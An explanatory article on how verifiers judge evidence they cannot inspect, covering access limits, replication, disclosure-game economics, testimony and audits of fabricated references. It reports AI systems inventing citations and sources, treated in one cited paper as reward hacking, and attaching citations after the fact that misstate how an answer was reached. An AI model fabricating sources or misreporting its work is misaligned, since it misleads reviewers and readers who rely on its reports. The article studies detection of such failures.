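# Evidence a verifier cannot check: private data, claimed experiments and inaccessible sources

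## What makes a piece of evidence uncheckable?

Evidence is uncheckable when whoever is judging a claim cannot inspect or reproduce it with the access, time and money available. Journal reviewers face this problem when a paper relies on patient records that a hospital will not release, as do auditors when a company describes a test but withholds the results. The problem is old, but it matters more now that AI systems write research reports, cite literature and describe experiments, and other AI systems often judge their claims.

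Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and search the web with little supervision) hands in a report on a new method for repairing faulty software. The agent writes that the method fixed 31 of 40 bugs, and supports this with "we ran 40 trials, see the internal log". It also cites an earlier paper, behind a journal's paywall, that supposedly found a similar rate. The agent is the claimant, the person or system that makes a claim and offers evidence for it. The verifier is whoever must decide whether to accept the figure, which could be a human reviewer, an auditor, or a model acting as judge. The verifier can open neither the log nor the paper, and so has only the two references and the claimant's account of what the sources contain.

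### Four situations that look alike

A log may exist on a server that the verifier cannot access. Access is often restricted for legitimate reasons. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* (Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler, 2026), an editorial in the biomedical *EXCLI Journal*, describes three groups of authors who told the journal within a few months that internal rules barred them from sharing individual patient data.

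Evidence may also be open in principle but too expensive to inspect or repeat. Anyone with a laboratory may try to repeat a published cancer experiment, but few can afford to. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and managed to repeat 50. Missing information was an obstacle as well as expense. Many of the papers left out key statistics, and the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

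A third possibility is that the agent ran its trials but didn't save the output. Sachinidis and colleagues point out that records are also lost in ordinary laboratories, where files go missing, storage systems change and researchers leave, until only the published summary remains.

Finally, the material may be fabricated, meaning that the reported source, number or action never existed. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, includes a report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title looks like that of a real regulation, but the checking system could not match it to any statute, judicial interpretation or other legal document. The failed search suggests that the regulation was fabricated but does not prove it, because a search for a real but obscure regulation could also fail.

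To the verifier, all four situations can look like a request that brings nothing back. Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, gives the clearest real case. As editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain* he handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and 2019, and for 41 of them he asked the authors for their raw data before sending the paper to reviewers. The authors of 21 withdrew. He rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient; in seven cases what arrived did not match the results in the paper. He suspects that some of the data had never existed. He also concedes that authors may have been unwilling to gather their files, may have wanted to mine the data for later papers, or may simply have preferred a journal that asked for less. He imagines some of them pleading a broken hard disk, which is what an unlucky author and a dishonest one would both report. (He asked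 only when results struck him as "too beautiful to be true", so the 40 failures out of 41 are no guide to manuscripts in general.)

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic citation checker that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish citations to nonexistent sources from citations to real sources outside its databases.

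### Checkable by whom?

Whether evidence is uncheckable depends on who is trying to check it. A librarian with a subscription can open a paper that another reader cannot, and a company may let an auditor see a log that it withholds from an outside reviewer. The UK Biobank, a British research collection with health data on about 500,000 people, does not put individual records on the open internet, but approved researchers can study them in a controlled environment. Sachinidis and colleagues accept that an institution may have grounds to keep patient data from the public, but they say its policy should not stop editors and reviewers from examining the data to verify a paper. They add that authors who invoke such a policy should show it to the editors. A claimant who cannot publish data therefore still needs to give a separate reason for withholding it from a verifier.

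Whether evidence can be checked depends on the reader's skill as well as access. *Statistical heartburn* examined four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab using only their printed numbers, after a request for the data brought a single reply, from the lab's communications specialist, who did not address the request and suggested running a replication. This was possible because several techniques can expose errors in reported statistics without the underlying data. For example, if ten people each answer a question with a whole number, their average can be 3.4 or 3.5 but never 3.47. A reader who knows this can catch an impossible average without seeing the data. Such a check can show that something is wrong, but not that the data are genuine, since an invented average can also be arithmetically possible.

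### From the citation to the claim

A verifier can ask four questions about any cited evidence: whether the source exists, whether it contains what the claimant attributes to it, whether the claim came from it, and whether the claim is true. A yes to one question does not settle the next.

An existence check tests whether the cited document, dataset or run exists, and even this requires deciding what counts as existing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats a real work cited with the wrong year as real because the error is clerical. A real title paired with another work's authors counts as fabricated because the combination identifies a work that nobody wrote.

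Once a source is found, an attribution check tests whether it supports the claim attached to it. This check catches misattribution, which is reporting a real number or source as support for something it does not describe. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI agents, includes an audit of 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to something real. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the exact figure depends on the grader. On either count, a verifier who checked only that the links worked would have passed hundreds of citations that do not support their claims.

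The origin of a quotation is harder to establish, because a careful reader can find it word for word in a paper and still be wrong about who said it. For decades medical writers quoted William H. Stewart, a former US Surgeon General, as having declared the fight against infectious disease over. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces the quotation to second-hand oral accounts of remarks he had made more than two decades before. A publication then printed it with an incorrect citation, and nobody has located a transcript of the speech.

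The origin of an AI system's answer can also be uncertain, even when the system cites a correct source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" and correctly cite a document that says so. But the model may have produced the answer from its training and attached the document afterwards, and the output would be identical either way. In the paper's experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact like this. The models are now old and the rate may have changed, but a supporting document still does not show how the claimant reached its answer.

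The last thing to check is whether the claim is true. A model can accurately quote a document that is wrong. The paywalled paper in the agent's report may exist, give a repair rate close to 31 in 40, and be where the agent found that rate, but still rest on a bad experiment. A failure earlier in the chain doesn't make the claim false, either. Wallat and colleagues also imagine a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about the city's nightlife, which is worthless as evidence for the claim.

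### Reproduction, replication, provenance and nonrepudiation

When the evidence is a piece of work, such as the 40 trials, four terms describe what a verifier might want to establish about it. Fields use some of these terms in contradictory ways, so the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defined two of them for science as a whole. Reproduction means obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means asking the same question again with newly collected data.

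Provenance is the record of where a result came from. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to judge the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

Nonrepudiation comes from computer security. One definition in the US standards agency's glossary, under NIST's *non-repudiation*, is protection against a person who falsely denies having performed an action. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, carry the idea over to experiments: a claimant should be able neither to alter nor to deny the record of what its computation produced. Their means is an attestation, a signed statement about the run from a party or device other than the claimant. (They use "replicability" for what the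 National Academies call reproducibility. The table follows the Academies.)

| Term | What it establishes | In the case of the 40 trials | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same data and code return the same result | The verifier runs the agent's program on the same 40 bugs and again counts 31 repairs | Whether the method works on other bugs |
| Replication | The finding holds with new data | The verifier collects 40 fresh bugs, applies the method and gets a similar rate | Whether the agent ever ran its own trials |
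| Provenance | Where the figure came from | A record ties "31 of 40" to one version of the program, one file of bugs and one run | Whether the record is honest, if the agent kept it |
| Nonrepudiation | The claimant cannot change or disown the record | An independent service signed the record as the run ended, so the agent cannot later turn 31 into 35 | Whether the trials were a fair test |

A successful replication would show that the method works, but the agent could still have invented its own 40 trials and guessed well. The Cornell lab's suggestion that its critics run a new study had the same flaw. The critics wanted to know whether the printed numbers were consistent with the data, and a new study with new diners could not have shown that.

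Each of these checks also needs its own materials, and claimants tend to supply the easier ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 24 systems that automate research, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces that a verifier needs to reproduce a particular run. With only the code, the verifier of the 40 trials might get 27 repairs or 33 and be unable to tell whether chance explains the difference.

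### Cheap claims and costly checks

None of this depends on AI, but AI has made plausible papers easier to produce. Writing one used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out a good deal of unreliable material before any reviewer saw it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has weakened this rough filter without making papers comparably easier to check. To check a paper, a reader has to find its central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Every verifier has to repeat this work, although the author sets out the argument only once.

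Tables are as easy to invent as prose. Keita and Homan print two small tables of results for a language-classification task, both made up, and ask the reader to pick out the one that came from a real experiment.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) puts the imbalance into a formula. Let R be the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C the cost of checking one of them decisively, and B the total checking capacity for the period. Verification pressure is then

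Λ = R × C / B

and the chance that any one claim gets a real check is 1 when Λ is at most 1, and 1/Λ above that. Take a venue that receives 1,000 claims a month, needs two hours for each, and has 1,000 reviewer hours. Λ is 2 and half the claims get checked. If the claims double and the hours do not, the share falls to a quarter. The formula assumes that reviewers pick claims at random, which they do not, so a venue with good instincts about where to look would do better than this. A venue could instead spread its hours over everything. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) works out that case: when manuscripts multiply by k and reviewers do not, each manuscript gets about 1/k of the attention.

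Actual figures are consistent with this. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites publishers' reports that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at Elsevier and more than 30% at Springer Nature. In data from a large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the eight years that the data cover, so the number accepted may have held roughly steady even though the acceptance rate fell. Steady reviewing capacity is still enough to raise Λ when submissions grow quickly.

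Evidence is hardest to check when the verifier cannot get access to it. The claimant only has to write "See the internal log", while the verifier must find out who holds the log, get permission, and then read it. Better AI tools for checking may cut the reading time, and in Achim's model such improvements raise the amount of verified knowledge, but they do not give the verifier access to the log.

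### What the verifier can do

The verifier can accept the agent's reported figure of 31 in 40 as it stands. It can give the figure some weight, but less than it would if the log were attached. It can also ask for the log, the program and its seeds, or the passage from the paywalled paper.

A verifier can also send the question to someone with access, such as a librarian for a paper or an auditor for a log. In the survey reported in *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, 200 of 210 journal editors would support a reviewer who asked to see raw data, although about one in six of them wanted a compelling reason first. If the data were confidential, some would offer to have an independent intermediary look at them, but would let the authors make the final decision on disclosure.

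The verifier can also refuse the evidence and treat the claim as unsupported. A verifier may take several of these courses in turn, as Miyakawa did when he asked for the data and rejected the papers whose authors sent too little. In 2020 his journal began requiring authors to deposit their underlying data before publication, unless the editors approved an exception for legal or ethical reasons.

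## How much should a claim count when the verifier cannot look behind it?

A claim that nobody can check is still evidence if claimants report success more often when they have succeeded than when they have not. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new information, gives its exact weight:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

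Suppose a verifier starts with a belief of 0.5 that a claim is true. Claimants report success in 95% of cases where the claim is true and in 60% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. Out of 1,000 such claims, half of them true, the verifier will hear 475 true reports of success and 300 false ones. A report is therefore true in 475 of 775 cases, so hearing one raises the verifier's belief only from 0.50 to 0.61.

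If the verifier requires a valid log, true claimants can supply one 95% of the time and false claimants can forge one 5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 19. From 500 true and 500 false claims, the verifier receives 475 genuine logs and 25 forged ones, so its belief in a claim that comes with a log rises to 0.95.

These rates are invented, but they show that the log is valuable because false claimants can rarely produce a passable one. True claimants succeed equally often in both cases, while the rate for false claimants drops from 60% to 5%. If false claimants could forge a passable log 30% of the time, the ratio would fall to about 3.2 and belief would rise only to 0.76. A false claimant can easily add the words "see the internal log" to a report, so mentioning a log that the verifier never sees barely changes the ratio.

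Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper on how people interpret information, makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the form of a signal has no bearing on how much it can convey. A table of results and a casual remark with the same likelihood ratio should change a verifier's belief equally. A signal that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false is neutral and should leave every belief unchanged. Milgrom also shows that the ranking of signals does not depend on the prior, so a sceptic and an enthusiast should agree that the log is better evidence than the bare report, though their final beliefs will still differ. A sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches only 0.15 after the report and 0.68 after the log.

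Several weak reports can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Seven reports, each with a ratio of 1.6, would together outweigh the log if they came from separate claimants, but not if they all came from one, because someone who would invent the first would probably invent the other six.

### When talk is cheap

How readily a false claimant reports success depends on what the report costs the claimant and what it might bring. Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be verified. In the classic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel find that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender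 in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In the standard example, a quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, and the sender wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b. Exact reporting cannot last, because if b were 0.1 and the receiver believed the reports, a sender with a quality of 0.5 would report 0.6, and the receiver would soon learn to discount them.

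A coarser language can survive. Let the sender say only "low" or "high", with the boundary between them at x. The receiver's best estimate is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". For the boundary to hold, a sender exactly on it must have no preference between the two words, so the estimate it would like, x + b, must lie midway between those two. That gives

x = 1/2 − 2b

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. "Low" then means something between 0 and 0.3, and "high" means anything from 0.3 to 1, so the receiver learns little. At b = 0.25, the boundary reaches zero, so every sender says "high" and the receiver learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel show more generally, under some further assumptions, that the best equilibrium is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

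A claimant who wants the verifier to accept a claim whether or not it is true is in a worse position than any of these senders. If a message that anyone could send without consequence raised the verifier's belief, every false claimant would send it too, and the ratio would fall to 1. The example with 60% therefore assumes that something such as conscience or fear of a random audit deters the other 40% of false claimants.

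Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models a sender who can use both free messages and messages that are costly to falsify. As the cost of falsification shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. This suggests there is no sharp line between evidence and mere assertion, and a screenshot that takes a minute to fake is close to mere assertion.

### Costs that fall on the false claimant

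Evidence helps a verifier tell honest claimants from dishonest ones when the dishonest find it harder to produce. Expense alone is not enough, because a certificate that costs both $100 does not help to distinguish them. Milgrom gives the example of Michael Spence's 1973 account of higher education. In that account, talented workers use degrees to signal their talent to employers, and this works because they buy more education than the less talented do.

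A guarantee has a similar property. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who cannot prove how good a product is, but can promise to pay the buyer if it fails. If the product works with probability π, the price is p and the promised payment is w, the seller earns on average

p − (1 − π)w

per sale. A promise of $100 costs $5 a sale if the product fails 5% of the time, and $40 if it fails 40% of the time. Grossman also imagines a lawyer who, instead of explaining every past case and why the losses were not his fault, offers to take $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss.

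Grossman concludes that a single seller facing buyers who dislike risk will offer a full warranty whether its product is good or bad, because buyers take anything less as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. Buyers therefore can't judge quality from the size of the warranty, but they no longer need to, because the seller bears the loss if the product fails.

A verifier could accept an uncheckable claim if the claimant agrees to pay if it proves wrong. Both sides must be able to observe the outcome later. The claim that a repair method works will be tested when someone uses the method on new bugs, but the claim that 40 trials took place last March may never be tested. Grossman himself remarks that even where guarantees are possible, they are rarer than the theory suggests. For example, people can buy health insurance, but not usually from their doctor.

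### Silence as the worst case

A missing log is also evidence. In the example with the ratio of 19, 5% of true claimants and 95% of false ones fail to supply a log, so its absence should lower belief from 0.5 to 0.05. If confidentiality rules stop half of the true claimants from handing over a log, its absence should lower belief only to 0.34.

This calculation treats the rates as fixed, but claimants choose what to show, and verifiers know this. Grossman and Milgrom each worked out the consequences in 1981, in what economists now call the unravelling argument. In Grossman's version, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are in it and cannot lie about the number, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, the buyer can reason that a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three", and likewise for any other number above zero,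 so the box is probably empty. If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and may as well disclose the number.

Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the argument with students' grades, starting from the highest. Grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students with 3.8 or more disclose theirs. An employer will then assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone else. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by disclosing. Once they do, the employer assumes that a silent student has 2.45, so the students above that disclose too. This continues until only a student at the bottom has no reason to disclose.

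Milgrom proves the result without following the steps. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never accept less than full disclosure would bring him. The buyer's beliefs are right on average, so salesmen as a group cannot average more than that. Each salesman therefore gets exactly what full disclosure would bring. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism".

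He then supposes that the salesman has N observations but the buyer can take in only k of them. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one reported. If a paper presents the best five of 40 runs, and the fifth scored 70%, a reader should by this reasoning assume that the other 35 scored 70% or less. The reader need not assume that they all failed, because lack of space is an honest reason for leaving them out.

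No one can lie in these models because anyone can check a disclosure for free afterwards. Grossman explains that if a seller made a checkable statement but would not guarantee it, buyers would assume he was lying and treat him as if he had said nothing. By that standard, if an agent could attach its log but writes "see the internal log" instead, the verifier should treat it as having said nothing and assume the worst.

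### Claimants who have nothing to show

The conclusion is too harsh for many real claimants. The argument assumes that disclosure is free and that the verifier knows the claimant has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is rarely possible outside a model.

A cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unravelling. If showing the evidence costs c, perhaps because a hospital must pay someone to remove patients' names, a claimant will disclose only when its quality exceeds the value the verifier gives a silent claimant by at least c. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's equation for this case gives a cut-off of 2c and values a silent claimant at c. At a cost of 0.1, claimants with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and the verifier should value each of them at 0.1. Once the cost reaches 0.5,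 nobody discloses and the verifier learns nothing from silence.

The other assumption is that every claimant has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. The answer later writers took up is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple case. A seller tests a product, and the test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, but one with a bad result says nothing, and the buyer cannot tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

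The effect can be calculated. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let half of all claimants be able to disclose theirs. Those who can will do so if their quality is above some cut-off t, and stay silent otherwise. Two groups are therefore silent:

- claimants with nothing to show, who make up 1/2 of the total and have an average quality of 1/2
- claimants who are hiding a poor result, who make up t/2 of the total and have an average quality of t/2

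At the cut-off, a claimant must gain nothing by switching between disclosure and silence, so t must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

t = (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The verifier therefore values a silent claimant at 0.41, which is below the overall average of 0.5 but well above zero. About 29% of silent claimants are hiding evidence. Their average quality is 0.21, but the verifier credits them with 0.41, at the expense of honest claimants who have no evidence.

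The same reasoning works for any share p of claimants who have nothing to show. If quality is spread evenly, the value of silence is √p / (1 + √p).

| Share of claimants with nothing to show | Value of silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.49 |

A verifier judges silence considerably less harshly if even a few claimants are silent for blameless reasons. If one in a hundred has nothing to show, the verifier values a silent claimant at 0.09, although nearly all of those who stay silent are hiding a bad result. Smith notes that this share, p, can also include people who have the information but cannot convey it credibly, so it covers a researcher bound by a confidentiality rule as well as one whose files have gone missing.

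The calculation assumes that claimants without evidence are as good on average as everyone else, which favors those who stay silent. An agent that never ran its trials also has no log, and there is no reason to assume it is of average quality. If fabricators make up a large part of the group without evidence, silence is worth less than 0.41. To apply Dye's correction, a verifier therefore needs to know why claimants of a given kind lack evidence, as well as how many of them do.

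Rappoport (2018), in *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, shows that the more evidence a claimant is likely to have, the more sceptical a receiver should be of an incomplete disclosure. In the published version, Rappoport (2025) gives the example of an entrepreneur who raises money over several rounds and must consider how each early disclosure will affect investors' scepticism later. By the same logic, missing records look worse for an institution known to archive every run than for a student working on a laptop.

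A claimant's later behaviour sometimes reveals that it was withholding evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe investors who learn some bad news from another source. If the managers then produce information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can infer that the managers had it all along. Similarly, if a claimant produces a log only after a critic has reported a worse result, a verifier may infer that the claimant already had the log.

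Giving partial credit for silence can also distort which projects people choose. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a person who must choose between a project that always yields 4 and one that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, and who can disclose the outcome at most half the time. The person cares only about how highly an observer values the outcome, and the observer cannot see which project was chosen. If the observer expected the safe project, they would value silence at 4. The person would then prefer the gamble, because they could disclose a 6 when able and hide a 0. The observer anticipates this, and in the only equilibrium the person takes the gamble, which yields 3 on average. A researcher who can hide failed runs has the same reason to prefer risky projects to reliable ones.

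This reasoning assumes that claimants care only about what the audience believes in the short run, but real claimants often have other motives. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. They may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Where such motives are strong, silence is better evidence that the claimant has nothing to show.

### Trusting a stranger's word

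A verifier needs to know how often claimants of a given kind tell the truth to calculate the likelihood ratio, but may have no figures for this. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer may believe in that position. They discuss the question as a problem about testimony, which covers anything a person comes to believe because someone else said it.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), arguing that we rely on witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Testimony is then evidence in the same way that smoke is evidence of fire. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says unless there is reason for doubt. Thomas Reid held in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764)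 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told. Tyler Burge defended a modern version of anti-reductionism in *Content Preservation* (1993).

The main objection to Hume, pressed by C. A. J. Coady in *Testimony* (1992), is that nobody has done the checking his account requires. Most people have compared very few reports with the facts, and much of what they count as experience, even their own date of birth, came from other people. Children also have to believe a great deal before they can test anything. Elizabeth Fricker answered in *Against Gullibility* (1994) with a more modest reductionism. In her view, a hearer has to assess whether this speaker is trustworthy on this occasion, and should watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but does not have to show that testimony in general is reliable.

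In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a difficult case for default trust. A man sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and the first sentence reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens. He knows nothing about these creatures, who might be habitual liars, use English words with other meanings, or fill their diaries with fiction. Nothing he knows counts against the report, so default trust appears to allow him to believe it. Lackey considers that irrational, and concludes that a hearer needs at least some positive reason to trust a speaker.

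An AI agent with no track record is more like the alien than like a human stranger. Reid based his case for default trust on his view of human nature, so it does not apply to a new kind of claimant without further argument.

When a speaker's record is unknown, a strict reductionist would not believe the claim on the speaker's word, but would keep their prior opinion until other evidence comes in. Fricker's version lets the verifier use what it knows about similar speakers and their motives, such as the 95% and 60% in the opening example. An anti-reductionist would accept the claim unless someone finds a reason to doubt it. Both camps would want more than the agent's word for its 31 repairs out of 40, because the agent may gain from being believed and has not attached a log that it could have attached. They still disagree about a passer-by who gives directions to the station and has nothing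 to gain from lying. A reductionist would need a reason to follow the directions, such as long experience of asking strangers the way, while an anti-reductionist would not.

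## How can a verifier tell a closed source from one that does not exist?

A verifier can often find out whether a source exists without opening it, because publication leaves records that the agent does not control. When a paper is paywalled, the publisher still lists it, a registry gives it a permanent identifier (usually a DOI, or digital object identifier), catalogues record its title and authors, and later papers cite it. These records are usually free to read. An invented paper has none of them, unless other people have copied the false reference. The verifier still needs access to the source to check whether it supports the claim.

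### How an existence check works

The check begins by splitting the reference into authors, title, year, journal or conference, and identifier. Software usually does this and makes mistakes. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that one program sometimes recovered only about 10 references from papers that had 50, because the list ran over several pages.

Next, the verifier follows the identifier, if there is one, and compares the result with the reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" whose identifier leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. A reader who clicked the link without comparing these details might assume the reference was genuine.

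The verifier then searches for the title in several indexes, since none is complete. Common choices are Crossref, which registers DOIs, the research catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, PubMed for medicine, and Google Scholar. Titles often differ by a few characters, so programs score how close they are. Sakai and colleagues use

similarity = 1 − d / L

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. A 60-character title with six wrong characters scores 0.9, which is their cut-off for a match.

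The authors and year have to match too. One reference in Ansari's collection names a real paper, "MuSR", but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts this as a hallucinated citation, the usual term for one made up by a language model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would not count it, because it counts only titles that match no real work.

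A person checks the doubtful cases. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, collected 464 suspicious references from papers on computing education and searched for each by hand. If they found no credible record, a second reviewer searched again. They called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and it contained demonstrably false information. For example, one reference placed an article on page 36 of a conference volume, but no article starts on that page. Such a mismatch is better evidence than a failed search of an index, because the verifier has looked exactly where the source should be.

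### What a failed search proves

Many real works are missing from the indexes. A report from the 1970s may exist only on paper, an article in a regional journal may have no English title, and a small workshop may never have registered its papers. Zhao and colleagues found that some references failed to match in every year they studied, including the years before ChatGPT. When they inspected such cases by hand, they usually found formatting problems or works outside the mainstream databases.

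The index can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors appeared not to match the records of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research. In 229 of them, the reference was correct and the error was in the publisher's data.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a source does not exist when a real one would probably have turned up. Nearly every recent article in a large medical journal has a DOI and a PubMed entry, so a search that finds neither is strong evidence that the article does not exist. Failing to find a 1974 report from a local agricultural station is weak evidence, because a genuine one might well be missing from every index.

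The number of unmatched references in a paper also matters, because a parsing error or a gap in an index may explain one but is less likely to explain nine. Sakai and colleagues searched by hand for the unmatched references in 2,950 papers and confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295. They did so in about 5% of papers with one unmatched reference, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more.

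*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, tries to determine automatically why some references go unmatched. It sorts them into those with a dead DOI, those whose best match scores at least 25%, and those whose best match scores lower. It attributes the second group to parsing errors and treats the third as probably invented. But an article that no index covers could also score below 25%, so a person still needs to check the third group.

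A search can also return an entry for a work that does not exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers cited but the team could not link to any real publication. Their procedure accepted a reference if several papers cited the same title, so it could accept an invented paper if enough people had copied the reference. Ansari traced one fake reference in a conference paper to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. He suspects that a language model learned the false reference from that version and repeated it.

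### How many references are invented?

Zhao and colleagues avoid judging each reference separately. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review; bioRxiv, a similar site for biology; SSRN, for social science and law; and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They matched 95.1% of the references by title in two databases. After they removed non-academic sources and repaired badly parsed titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those in Google Scholar.

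Some of the references that remained were still real. The team therefore measured the usual failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess after that. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. This aggregate estimate does not identify which references are fake. It would be too high if something else had made real references harder to match after 2022, though Zhao and colleagues think it is more likely too low because they count only invented titles.

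In *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues identified individual fake references by examining 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team retrieved the record behind each reference that had an identifier and compared the two. If they disagreed, and filters had not removed the case as a false alarm, the team searched four databases for the title. It classified the reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

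Of 97.1 million references checked in this way, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The automated system had a precision of 91%: that share of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

Reports of this audit often confuse the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers with the share of papers that contain at least one. A urinary surgery paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were invented adds 18 to the count of fabricated references but only one to the count of affected papers.

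| Period | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 in 2,828, or 3.5 per 10,000 |
| 2025 | 51.3 at the end of the year | 1 in 458 over the whole year, or 21.8 per 10,000 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277, or 36.1 per 10,000 |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase and then lists the shares of papers with fabricated references. The 12-fold figure comes from the count of fabricated references, which rose from 4 to 51.3. The share of papers containing them rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025, and tenfold by early 2026.

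The two audits also disagree about how common the problem is. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 hallucinated citations per 10,000 references in PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their figure for the end of 2025 comes to about 1.3 per 10,000 references, a 20-fold difference. Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers, many of which could be fabricated, and they do not know how many fakes their filters let through. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real works as hallucinated. Both audits show a steep rise, but the true level in biomedicine could lie anywhere between their estimates.

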